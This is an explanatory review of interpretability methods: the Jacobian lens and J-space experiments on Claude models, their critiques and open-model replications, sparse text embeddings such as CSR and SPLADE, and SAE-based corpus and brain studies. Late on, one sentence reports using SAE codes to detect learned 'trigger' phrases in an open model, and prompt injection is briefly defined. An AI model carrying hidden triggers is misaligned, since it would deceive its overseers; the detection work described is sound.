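Suppose someone changes the activation h at one layer and one token position by a small amount δ. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the last layer's activations at this position and at later ones. If δ is small, the shift is approximately linear in δ, and the matrix that describes it is called the Jacobian. This matrix differs between texts and between pairs of positions, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

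J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t.

This gives one square matrix per layer. To predict a token, the model multiplies the last layer's activation by its unembedding matrix, which has one row w for each token and produces one score per token. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the average effect of δ on a token's score is therefore

w·(Jδ) = (Jᵀw)·δ.

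The vector v = Jᵀw is the token's J-lens vector at that layer. It points in the direction that raises the token's score most, on average, at the current position and later ones.

Averaging over contexts removes effects that cancel, even when they are large. Suppose that a step along the first axis raises the score of "bridge" by 0.5 in every context, while a step along the second axis raises it by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The J-lens vector for "bridge" is then (0.5, 0), because the second axis has an average effect of zero despite having the larger effect in every context.

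One can also use J to read an activation h. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, computes Jh and applies the model's final step to get a ranked list of tokens. An older method, the logit lens, applies the final step to h directly, as if every layer used the last layer's coordinates. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, compares the two on the open model Gemma-3-4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26 of 34. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top token at layers 22 to 24, although the word is neither in the prompt nor a sensible next token.

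### Why the limit on k matters

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its activations, so the J-lens vectors are an overcomplete dictionary. They may span the whole activation space, and in the middle layers they spread over most of its dimensions. If they span it, linear projection would count all of an activation as something the model can put into words.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the number of atoms. They define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of at most k J-lens vectors, with non-negative weights. This set is a union of cones. An activation's J-space component is its sparse projection onto the J-space, and the remainder is its non-J-space component. The J-space isn't a subspace, because the sum of two points that use 25 atoms each may need 50.

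The size of the component depends on k, because allowing more atoms can only bring the nearest point closer. Gurnee and colleagues call the choice of k somewhat arbitrary and use different values in different experiments, typically 25 or fewer.

Even a random dictionary would capture part of an activation, because some of its many atoms would partly align with the activation by chance. With 100,000 random atoms in 5,000 dimensions, for example, the best 16 capture nearly 5% of a vector's squared length and the best 25 nearly 7%. A small J-space component is therefore hard to interpret without a random dictionary for comparison.

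### Gradient pursuit

Finding the nearest point exactly would require a search over sets of tokens, so Gurnee and colleagues approximate it with gradient pursuit. Like matching pursuit, this algorithm adds one atom at a time, but it also adjusts the weights of the atoms it has already chosen. A non-negative version works as follows:

1. Compute the residual, and add the atom that has the largest positive inner product with it.
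2. Compute the inner product of the residual with every chosen atom. These numbers are the gradient, which shows how each weight should change to reduce the error.
3. Change all the chosen weights in proportion to the gradient, with the step size that reduces the error most. Set any weight that becomes negative to zero.
4. Return to the first step until k atoms have been chosen.

Orthogonal matching pursuit would solve for the best weights after each selection. Gradient pursuit takes only one step towards them, which is cheaper.

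For the earlier point (2.2, 1.6), the first two selections give the same code as matching pursuit. One more gradient step on the same two atoms lowers the weight of d₃ from 2.6 to 2.22 and the error from 0.48 to 0.29. Further steps approach the exact code.

Like orthogonal matching pursuit, the algorithm can still choose the wrong atoms, and this dictionary makes that likely. Donoho and Elad's condition guarantees a unique code with 25 atoms only if every two atoms have an inner product below 1/49, and the vectors for "big" and "bigger" surely have a larger one. The algorithm therefore finds a good sparse description of the activation, but there may be a nearer point, and other descriptions may also fit.

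Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *J-CoT*, use the same kind of dictionary with a different solver. They minimise

½‖h − Dz‖² + λ₁ Σ zᵢ + ½λ₂ Σ zᵢ²

over non-negative codes, so the number of active tokens can vary with the activation. The last term helps when atoms are similar. If two atoms were identical and needed a total weight of 2, the first two terms would be the same for any split. The squares add up to 4 if one atom has all the weight and to 2 if each has half, so the solver divides the weight equally. This makes the code more stable but less sparse. Wu and colleagues pass these codes from one round of a model's reasoning to the next instead of written text, and report results at least as good as those of the methods they tested that pass on whole activations.

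### Swapping and removing concepts

Two of the operations in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments use ordinary linear projection and involve no search for a sparse code. The first exchanges two concepts. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the J-lens vectors of two tokens, such as "spider" and "ant". The coordinates of the activation along them are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse. If c′ is c with its two entries exchanged, the new activation is

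h′ = h + V(c′ − c).

For example, suppose the two vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (2.2, 1.6, 5). Its coordinates are 1 and 2, so the swap changes them to 2 and 1 and gives (2.6, 0.8, 5). The part perpendicular to both vectors, here the 5, stays the same. The inner products are 2.2 and 2.6, so exchanging those would have mixed up the two concepts. The pseudoinverse corrects only for the overlap between these two vectors. If "web" is also active and its vector overlaps with that of "spider", the spider coordinate includes part of it.

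The second operation is ablation. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues find the ten most strongly active J-lens vectors and set the activation's projection onto each of them to zero. They exclude any token among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid removing words the model was about to produce. For a fixed set of tokens, ablation is a linear map, but the set changes with the activation, so the whole procedure isn't linear.

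Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the main ones on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and ran some on Claude Opus 4.6.

### Splitting a concept in two

To test whether the J-space component matters more than the rest, Gurnee and colleagues needed concept vectors that weren't derived from the J-lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before Claude answered the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then used gradient pursuit with k = 16 to split the resulting vector into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

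Researchers asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the item's representation for that of another item in the same category. They counted the swap as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs. Swapping along the J-lens vectors themselves succeeded in 88% of trials.

A second experiment used questions with an unspoken intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider first. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They represented each intermediate concept by the average activation over prompts that imply it in different ways, minus the average over all intermediate concepts, and split this with k = 25. Here the J-space component had roughly 10% to 15% of the variance,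 and success meant that the new answer became the most likely output. The results of the two experiments were:

| What they swapped | Naming the item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows that the remainder affects the answer mostly indirectly, through later layers that write the concept back into the J-space. Swapping the remainder sometimes changes the answer when the researchers allow this rewriting, but rarely does when they prevent it.

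Part of the first experiment's result follows from the definitions, which makes it less impressive. Gradient pursuit leaves a remainder that is nearly perpendicular to the 16 chosen J-lens vectors. A vector's inner product with a token's J-lens vector gives its average effect on that token's score, so on average the remainder has almost no direct effect on the scores of the 16 tokens. The researchers also rescaled every change to the same size, so the comparison measures each part's effect per unit of length, not its contribution in normal use. The J-space component holds 6% to 7% of the variance, so before rescaling it is only about a quarter as long as the whole concept vector.

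The second experiment is stronger because the J-lens vector for "ant" is not defined by its effect on the score of "6". The vectors for a concept and its answer might still overlap, however, so that swapping one partly swaps the other. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly and compared the depths at which the two swaps took effect. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

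The swaps were far less reliable when the same vector was used in many kinds of prompt. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals or number words in 16 kinds of prompt, such as ones asking for a country's capital, language or continent. The appropriate answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Failures were concentrated where the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly active, especially for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for number tokens.

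### What ablation damages

Removing the contents of the J-space should impair a model only on tasks that need it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by ablating the J-space in Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks, at three strengths that differed in the number of layers ablated. Even the heaviest ablation had almost no effect on five tasks: answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether sentences are grammatical. On seven others, the ablated model performed well below the smaller Haiku 4.5: multi-step questions, trivia questions, analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. Ablation impaired performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly.

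Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space is needed for flexible reasoning and not for automatic processing. But the damaged tasks also require the model to produce the answer itself, while in the undamaged ones it chooses from given options or copies from a text. MMLU and trivia questions both test factual knowledge, yet only the trivia score collapsed. Because a J-lens vector raises the chance of saying a word now or later, removing it could make the model less able to produce the right words even if its reasoning is intact. Excluding likely next tokens from the removal protects only the words that are about to appear.

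A more targeted experiment supports the distinction better. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. For a Spanish passage, they swapped Spanish for French in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so information about the language must also be available somewhere the swap doesn't reach. This pattern held across eight passages, but Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space.

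### How many atoms are active

The usual limit of 25 comes from a measurement by Gurnee and colleagues. At each layer and position, they added J-lens vectors to the code until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction from a control set of the same size. They call this count the occupancy. The median occupancy was near zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 in the middle layers. With that many atoms, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10% more of the activations' variance than the random directions did.

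This leaves most of the variance outside the J-space. Only a small fraction of the atoms in an SAE's dictionary aligned with the J-space. The rest were mostly for syntax and other low-level bookkeeping.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, argue that a count of 25 active atoms may overstate the number of separate thoughts, because several tokens often describe aspects of the same thing. Their comment is one of the invited comments that Anthropic published with the paper, collected as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

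An experiment with lists of 80 words supports this. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read ranked among the top 25 tokens in at least one middle layer, and only one or two did in any single layer. When the words all came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't read yet. The model seems to represent the category, which the dictionary can only describe with many animal names. This resembles feature splitting in SAEs, except that here the vocabulary determines how finely a concept is divided.

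The vocabulary also determines which concepts can have an atom. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, has no token of its own and appears as "prompt" and "injection". Some abstract concepts may be spread over so many tokens that nobody would recognise them. A list of tokens also leaves out how concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all be active, but the code doesn't show that the spider has the eight legs. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that they can't make sense of some of the token lists.

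### What the average Jacobian selects

It isn't obvious why an average of so many different Jacobians should give useful directions. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer an explanation from statistics. Suppose one wanted the best linear prediction of the model's average future activations at the last layer, y, from the present activation h. The least-squares solution is the matrix

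Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

If h is Gaussian, Stein's lemma implies that this matrix equals the average Jacobian. The J-lens would then give the best linear prediction of the model's final representation.

The equality fails for other distributions. Suppose the output is h³, where h is a single number with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The derivative, 3h², has an average of 3. If h is Gaussian, the least-squares slope is also 3. But if h is always 1 or −1, the output equals h and the slope is 1. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object to the argument because transformers' activations are far from Gaussian and contain a few extremely large values. Yan and colleagues themselves derive a formula for the discrepancy. They find that it shrinks towards the last layer of the open model Qwen3-8B, which could explain why the J-lens works poorly in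 early layers.

There is also a reason to hope that the equality doesn't hold too closely. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues in his commentary that regression finds the wrong thing, because a regression from "basketball" in a middle layer to the final layer also captures whatever the model usually goes on to compute from it. A Jacobian describes the effect of a change too small to set off that further computation, so it stays closer to what the activation contains now. Gurnee and colleagues similarly found that the tuned lens, which trains a linear map to predict the output, tends to skip unspoken intermediate steps.

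Ostrow and colleagues give an account that doesn't need Gaussian activations. For a direction u of length 1, they write the size of the average response as a product:

‖Ju‖ = a(u) · ρ_lag(u) · ρ_context(u).

Here a is the average size of the response to a small change along u. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the response is across later token positions and across contexts. In the "bridge" example, the second axis has a response of size 2 but a context consistency of 0, so its product is 0. The first has a response of 0.5 and a consistency of 1.

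None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along u. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction chosen this way can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. The small share that Gurnee and colleagues found is unsurprising because the method, unlike training an SAE for reconstruction, doesn't select directions for the variance they explain.

Some of the other evidence for a workspace also looks less surprising in this light. Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens's top token tends to persist across neighbouring positions, and that in the middle layers the next feed-forward block amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. The method partly selects for both properties, because averaging over later positions favours slow changes and averaging Jacobians favours directions with large, consistent effects.

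The same theory shows how the atoms are related to one another. Any matrix J has a singular value decomposition, which describes it as a set of input directions pᵢ, matching output directions qᵢ and strengths σᵢ. The J-lens vector of a token with unembedding row w is

v = Σᵢ σᵢ(qᵢ·w)pᵢ.

Each token's atom is a mixture of the same input directions. If a few directions are much stronger than the others, many atoms lean towards them and overlap more, which makes sparse codes more ambiguous.

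Ostrow and colleagues tested their predictions on an ideal statistical filter and a small transformer, each predicting tokens from an artificial process with known hidden states. The results support their account of what the J-lens selects, but the experiments didn't test how a large model uses the selected directions.

Yan and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total. When they averaged over only the top 10% to 20% of positions, the lens was significantly better at finding correct intermediate concepts. So although this dictionary isn't trained, its atoms still depend on the choice of text and positions to average over.

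### Reading directions used as building blocks

A J-lens vector describes how changes to an activation affect a token's score. It is therefore more like a row of an SAE's encoder, which reads from the activation, than an atom, which adds to it. Sparse decomposition still uses J-lens vectors as atoms, and whether this is appropriate depends on the coordinates.

Murphy and Brostow (2026) point out in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that changing a layer's coordinates with any invertible matrix M, then undoing the change in the following layers, leaves the model's behaviour the same. An activation h becomes Mh, and a J-lens vector v becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀv. This preserves the inner product between h and v but generally changes lengths and angles.

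Suppose that a token's J-lens vector is (1, 1) and the activation is also (1, 1), so this one atom explains the activation completely. If we stretch the first axis by a factor of ten, the activation becomes (10, 1) and the J-lens vector becomes (0.1, 1). Their inner product is still 2, and the model computes the same thing as before, but the atom now explains only about 4% of the activation's squared length.

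The 10% figure for variance therefore depends on the model's own coordinates, and squared length in those coordinates may not measure importance. Xiao and Wilson found a similar dependence when they stretched the data for SAEs. The success rates of the swaps are more informative because they measure behaviour, although the split into a component and a remainder also depends on the coordinates.

### Results on open models

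Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of Claude models, so independent checks have to use open models. Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens computed from only 25 prompts of 128 tokens. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. He is not convinced that all the detailed claims about its structure are right or hold for other models. On some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the two steps may not always be clearly separate.

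Nanda also expects errors to matter more for interventions than for reading. Averaging over contexts gives only a noisy version of a concept's direction, so an ablation removes only part of the concept, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also adds more error. He considers the J-lens about as useful as SAEs. It takes fewer resources to build and is easier to use, while SAEs probably find more of the important concepts, along with many more unimportant ones.

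Murphy and Brostow computed J-lens vectors for 45 open language, vision and multimodal models. They compared 23 language models from five families by checking whether words with similar J-lens vectors in one model also have similar ones in another. Agreement in late layers averaged 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the unembedding rows alone, on a scale where unrelated models score about 0 and identical arrangements score 1. A rotation fitted on some words could also map the vectors of other words from one language model to another. Steering with these mapped vectors had 92% of the effect achieved with the best unrestricted linear map.

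The vectors therefore work as steering directions in models other than Claude, and more than one model shares their arrangement. However, Murphy and Brostow use "J-space" to mean the geometry of all the J-lens vectors, not the set of their sparse non-negative sums. Their results support this way of computing a dictionary, but they didn't test whether sparse codes over it are the right description of an activation.

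## Sparse embeddings for search and text analysis

The language model codes discussed so far describe the activation at one token, but search tools usually need a single vector for a whole text, called a text embedding. A language model converts the text into a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, and training gives related texts similar vectors. To find documents that answer a question, a program embeds the question and looks for the documents whose vectors have the highest inner products with the question's vector.

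These embeddings are dense, meaning that nearly all their entries are non-zero. Some researchers replace them with longer vectors in which only a few entries are active. This can make search more efficient, and the entries may have recognisable meanings. Most published tests concern efficiency.

### Reading a score off two codes

Suppose a query about French rail strikes has three active coordinates: "rail transport" with a weight of 1.2, "strikes" with 0.9 and "France" with 0.5. A document has "rail transport" with 0.8, "strikes" with 1.0 and "wages" with 0.7. They share two coordinates, so their score is

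1.2 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.96 + 0.90 = 1.86.

Rail transport and strikes each account for about half of the match. Someone who wanted other railway news could set "strikes" to zero in the query, which would lower this document's score to 0.96.

The score of two dense embeddings is also a sum over coordinates, but the individual terms don't explain the score, because rotating the whole space changes each coordinate's contribution while leaving every score the same.

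Sparse codes also suit an inverted index, which stores, for each coordinate, a list of the texts where it is active. A search for the query above reads only three of these lists and skips every text that appears in none of them.

The drawback is that comparing sparse codes treats different coordinates as unrelated, even when their atoms are similar. Take two of the atoms from the first section, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). If one text's code uses only d₁ and another's uses only d₃, each with coefficient 1, their reconstructions have an inner product of 0.6, but their codes have an inner product of 0. A search could therefore fail to match a text coded as "labrador" with one coded as "dog". Splitting and absorption make such cases likely in an ordinary SAE, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good search results.

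### Training codes for comparison

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Matryoshka*, therefore train an SAE on both reconstruction and comparison. Their method, Contrastive Sparse Representation (CSR), takes embeddings from an existing model, leaves that model unchanged, and computes codes with a TopK encoder. The loss is

L(k) + L(4k)/8 + βL_aux + γL_con.

L(k) is the squared reconstruction error with k active latents. L(4k) is the same error with four times as many, which helps one SAE work at several sparsity levels. L_aux is the term that Gao and colleagues used against dead latents. For a text i in a batch, the contrastive term is

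L_con = −log[exp(zᵢ·zᵢ) / (exp(zᵢ·zᵢ) + Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ))],

where j runs over the other texts. If a code has an inner product of 2 with itself and 1 with the only other text, the loss is 0.31. If the two codes share no coordinates, it drops to 0.13. The term therefore pushes different texts towards different latents. For text classification and clustering, Wen and colleagues treated texts from the same category as matches, so training used the category labels.

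Wen and colleagues cite a theorem that, under mild conditions, a contrastive loss like CSR's with non-negative codes has a unique solution with disentangled features. But the theorem covers only the contrastive loss, and CSR also minimises reconstruction error. They didn't test what any of the coordinates mean.

### How many active latents are enough

The main competitor to sparse embeddings is Matryoshka representation learning (MRL), which trains an embedding so that its first 8, 16 or 32 entries also work on their own. OpenAI and Google offer embeddings that users can shorten this way. *MIC* (2026) describes this shortening as an orthogonal projection onto the first m coordinates. The projection is linear and uses the same subspace for every text, whereas TopK chooses coordinates separately for each text.

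Wen and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using the same pretrained image model as a starting point. These are the percentages of images whose nearest neighbour in the training set had the right label:

| Active numbers | Shortened dense (MRL) | SAE without L_con | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.2 | 67.1 | 67.8 |
| 16 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 69.2 |
| 32 | 69.5 | 68.9 | 70.2 |
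| 256 | 70.6 | 70.4 | 71.3 |

The full 2,048-number embedding scored 71.2, so eight active latents preserve most of the accuracy. Most of the advantage over MRL at that length comes from sparse coding itself.

The contrastive term matters more for text. Wen and colleagues trained codes on 4,096-dimensional embeddings, with 32 of 16,384 latents active. On a test of finding answers to financial questions, the full embedding scored 62.7, CSR 57.5 and the SAE without the contrastive term 49.2. CSR came closer to the full embedding on classifying bank customers' questions, scoring 91.0% compared with 92.2%.

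CSR also beat most dense embeddings of 256 numbers, which took more than twice as long to search. That comparison favours CSR, because it trained on each dataset's training examples while the dense embeddings came ready-made from other models. Even so, the best of them, Stella, scored higher than CSR at finding evidence for scientific claims, 77.5 to 71.2.

Search is faster with sparse codes because two codes rarely share active entries. If all h coordinates are equally common, two codes with k active entries share k²/h of them on average. For k = 32 and h = 16,384, that is one shared entry for every 16 pairs. A larger dictionary therefore reduces the number of multiplications. With k = 2 and h = 8,192, Wen and colleagues counted about 4,000 times fewer multiplications than for dense vectors of length 2. Search time falls by much less, because the program still has to compare the positions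 of the active entries. They claim a 61-fold speedup over the full text embedding, but the figure in their table of relative search times is 37.6.

### A fairer comparison and a successor

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CSRv2*, compared the methods using the same embedding model, e5-Mistral-7B, and report using the same training data for all of them. They also introduced a new version with three changes:

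- Training starts with k = 64 and lowers it gradually to the target. TopK sends a training signal only to active latents, so starting at k = 2 leaves most of them dead.
- The contrastive term uses labelled matches, such as a question and a document that answers it.
- Training also adjusts the embedding model itself.

At k = 2, these changes reduced the share of dead latents from over 80% to about 20%. The following are average scores on eight search tasks, where 100 would mean a perfect order among the top ten results:

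| Active numbers | MRL | CSR | CSRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.6 | 16.1 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 24.6 | 23.5 | 39.0 |
| 16 | 34.3 | 34.8 | 43.4 |
| 32 | 39.7 | 43.2 | 46.6 |
| 64 | 44.1 | 45.2 | 47.9 |

The full embedding scored 49.4. On search, the original CSR was slightly behind MRL with 2 or 4 active numbers and only half a point ahead with 16. But averaged over all six types of task, including classification, it was about ten points ahead at each of these lengths.

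Comparing codes by their number of active values also favours sparse codes, because an index has to store the positions of those values as well as the values themselves. A position among 16,384 takes 14 bits. If each value takes 16 bits, a code with 32 active latents needs as much space as a dense vector of 60 numbers. It is therefore fairer to compare CSR at 32, which scores 43.2, with MRL at 64, which scores 44.1. CSRv2 still scores higher than both, at 46.6.

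Guo and colleagues report that searching a million texts with CSRv2 at k = 2 was about 300 times faster than with the full embedding, and about seven times faster than with MRL embeddings of similar accuracy. These figures exclude the time to compute the embeddings. In a separate measurement with a 4-billion-parameter model, embedding took about 160 milliseconds per text, while searching with vectors of 4,096 numbers took at most 69 milliseconds per query. A short query should take less time to embed than a document, but the total waiting time would probably still improve by much less than a factor of 300.

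To see what individual latents respond to, they took the ten film reviews that activated each one most and asked a language model to summarise what the reviews had in common. With k = 64, many latents responded to recognisable sentiments, but some responded to neutral words such as "I" or "today". With k = 2, each active latent consistently matched either positive or negative sentiment.

They report no score for these summaries, so we don't know how well the summaries would predict a latent's behaviour on new reviews. The sharper division at k = 2 is also less surprising given that the film reviews belong to the classification tasks, where training treats texts with the same label as matches. The labels here are positive and negative.

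### Vocabulary words as coordinates

Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant introduced SPLADE in 2021. It uses one coordinate for each token in a language model's vocabulary, so the coordinates have names in advance. They designed it to improve on keyword search. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a query containing "car" and a document containing "automobile", which exact matching fails to connect. SPLADE can give the document some weight on "car" even if the word never appears in it.

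It uses BERT's ability to guess hidden words. At each position i, the model computes a score sᵢⱼ for every token j in its vocabulary. As *CASPER* (2025) sets out, the weight of token j for the whole text is

wⱼ = maxᵢ log(1 + ReLU(sᵢⱼ)).

If "car" scores −1, 0.5 and 3 at three positions, its weight is log 4, or about 1.39. The logarithm stops a single token from dominating, since a score of 30 would give a weight of only 3.43.

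Training rewards correct rankings and adds a penalty that, according to *LLMs as Sparse Retrievers* (2025), approximates the average number of operations needed to compute a score. The penalty squares each token's average weight over a batch of texts and adds up the squares. It would be 1 if every text put a weight of 1 on the same token, but 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if half of the texts put that weight on one token and half on another. The penalty therefore discourages tokens that are active in nearly every text, which would have very long lists in the index.

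SPLADE remains competitive. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, its third version averaged 47.4 on the eight search tasks with 40 active tokens per query and 400 per document, close to CSRv2's 47.9 with 64 active entries. When they cut both models to 16, SPLADE fell to 39.4 and CSRv2 to 43.4, though SPLADE was still better on three of the tasks. With two active entries, SPLADE scored only 11.3. Unlike CSRv2, SPLADE isn't trained for codes this short.

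*The Pre-Training Study of Expanded-SPLADE Models on Web Document Titles* (2026) examines a SPLADE variant with a modified vocabulary layer, and *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026) combines SPLADE with SAEs. *Latent Terms* (2026) cautions that competitive search takes considerably more than adding a layer that predicts hidden words.

SPLADE's token names are easier to read than unlabelled latents, but they could still mislead. If the model put weight on an irrelevant token in both a query and its matching document, that token would help the ranking as much as a relevant one. Guo and colleagues scored only the rankings, so their comparison doesn't test whether a weight on "car" means the text is about cars.

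### Describing images with words

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) uses named atoms to explain an existing embedding. CLIP is a pair of networks that map images and captions into the same space, so a picture of a dog lies near the caption "a dog". As Rocchi and colleagues describe it, SpLiCE takes CLIP's embeddings of words as a fixed dictionary D and finds the code c that minimises

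‖a − Dc‖² + λ‖c‖₁,

where a is the image's embedding. SPLADE learns which weights to assign, but SpLiCE solves for each code and doesn't retrain CLIP.

The atom for "dog" is CLIP's own vector for the word, so its name is correct in that sense. But an image with weight on "dog" may not show a dog, because word vectors overlap and the penalty can favour the wrong words, as in the three-atom example. Checking this would require comparing the codes with what people say is in the images.

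In *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Subspaces (SLiCS)*, Li, Phan and colleagues (2025) object that SpLiCE depends on the words chosen for its dictionary and explains images only one at a time. They instead learn several atoms for each labelled concept, such as "animal", using a version of k-SVD with non-negative weights. During training, a concept's atoms must have zero weight on images without its label.

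A user can then search for images with similar animals and ignore the background. The program projects the query image's embedding onto the cone of the animal atoms and looks for images close to the result. Li and colleagues report that these searches are more precise than searches with whole embeddings, which is some evidence that the groups match their labels.

However, it doesn't show that a group contains only the named concept. Searches worked better when the program projected an image's embedding onto one concept's cone alone than when it decomposed the embedding into all of its active concepts. Li and colleagues explain that the single projection stays closer to the original embedding and preserves more of its information. Some of that information may well belong to other concepts whose atoms overlap with the animal atoms.

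### Exploring collections of text

Most of the methods above aim at better or faster search. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE codes to learn what a collection of documents contains. Researchers can compare how often each latent fires in two collections, look for latents that unexpectedly occur together, or group documents using only the latents relevant to a question.

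Jiang and colleagues compared language models' answers and found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than nine other leading models. They also used the codes to find "trigger" phrases that the open model Tulu-3 had learned from its training data. Researchers can check findings like these by reading the answers or searching the training data, so they don't have to rely on a latent's label alone.

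Jiang and colleagues also report that SAE codes were better than dense embeddings at finding texts with a given property. If the search selects latents by their descriptions, this result is indirect evidence that the descriptions are useful. But a search can succeed with several roughly relevant latents even if some of their descriptions are wrong.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) addresses a statistical problem with this kind of exploration. An SAE provides thousands of possible differences between two collections, and some will look real by chance. With 16,000 independent latents and no true differences, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 800. The paper therefore generates many hypotheses and tests them formally. The SAE is trained on an outside corpus, so the hypotheses don't come from the same data used to test them.

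Such a test can show that a latent fires more often in one collection, but not that its label is correct. If a latent labelled "criticism of the government" actually responds to any mention of ministers, a researcher could wrongly conclude that one collection is more critical when it only mentions ministers more often. To test the label, the researcher would have to check whether the latent also fires on texts that mention ministers without criticising them.

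### Predicting brain responses

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) uses SAE latents to study which properties of a sentence different parts of the brain respond to. Researchers have long used language models' activations to predict brain activity, but the activations are thousands of unlabelled numbers, so even a good prediction explains little. Lepori and colleagues replace the activations with SAE latents and add surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is in its context.

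One study used fMRI scans, which measure activity in small volumes of brain tissue called voxels, from eight people listening to 200 varied sentences. Its method recovered earlier interpretations of two groups of voxels, one that responds to processing difficulty and one that responds to how abstract a sentence's meaning is. The results also suggested that a third group, which nobody had characterised before, responds to content about people.

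The agreement with earlier work supports the method as a whole, including how it interprets latents. The third group has no earlier result to compare with, so its interpretation needs a different check. One could test whether the voxels respond as predicted to new sentences that differ in whether they concern people but match in length, difficulty and abstractness. This would be useful because 200 sentences are few compared with the number of latents in a typical SAE, and several combinations of latents could predict the same responses.

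A common set of latents predicted activity across the regions of the language network in the frontal and temporal lobes. Surprisal alone explained the frontal regions relatively well. The best predictors overall were latents that tend to capture the most general information in the language model's activations. Lepori and colleagues take this as a sign of a real correspondence between the model's representations and the brain's. But a correctly labelled latent could predict a voxel's activity without the brain computing with the same feature, since the latent and the voxel could respond to the same property of the sentence in different ways.
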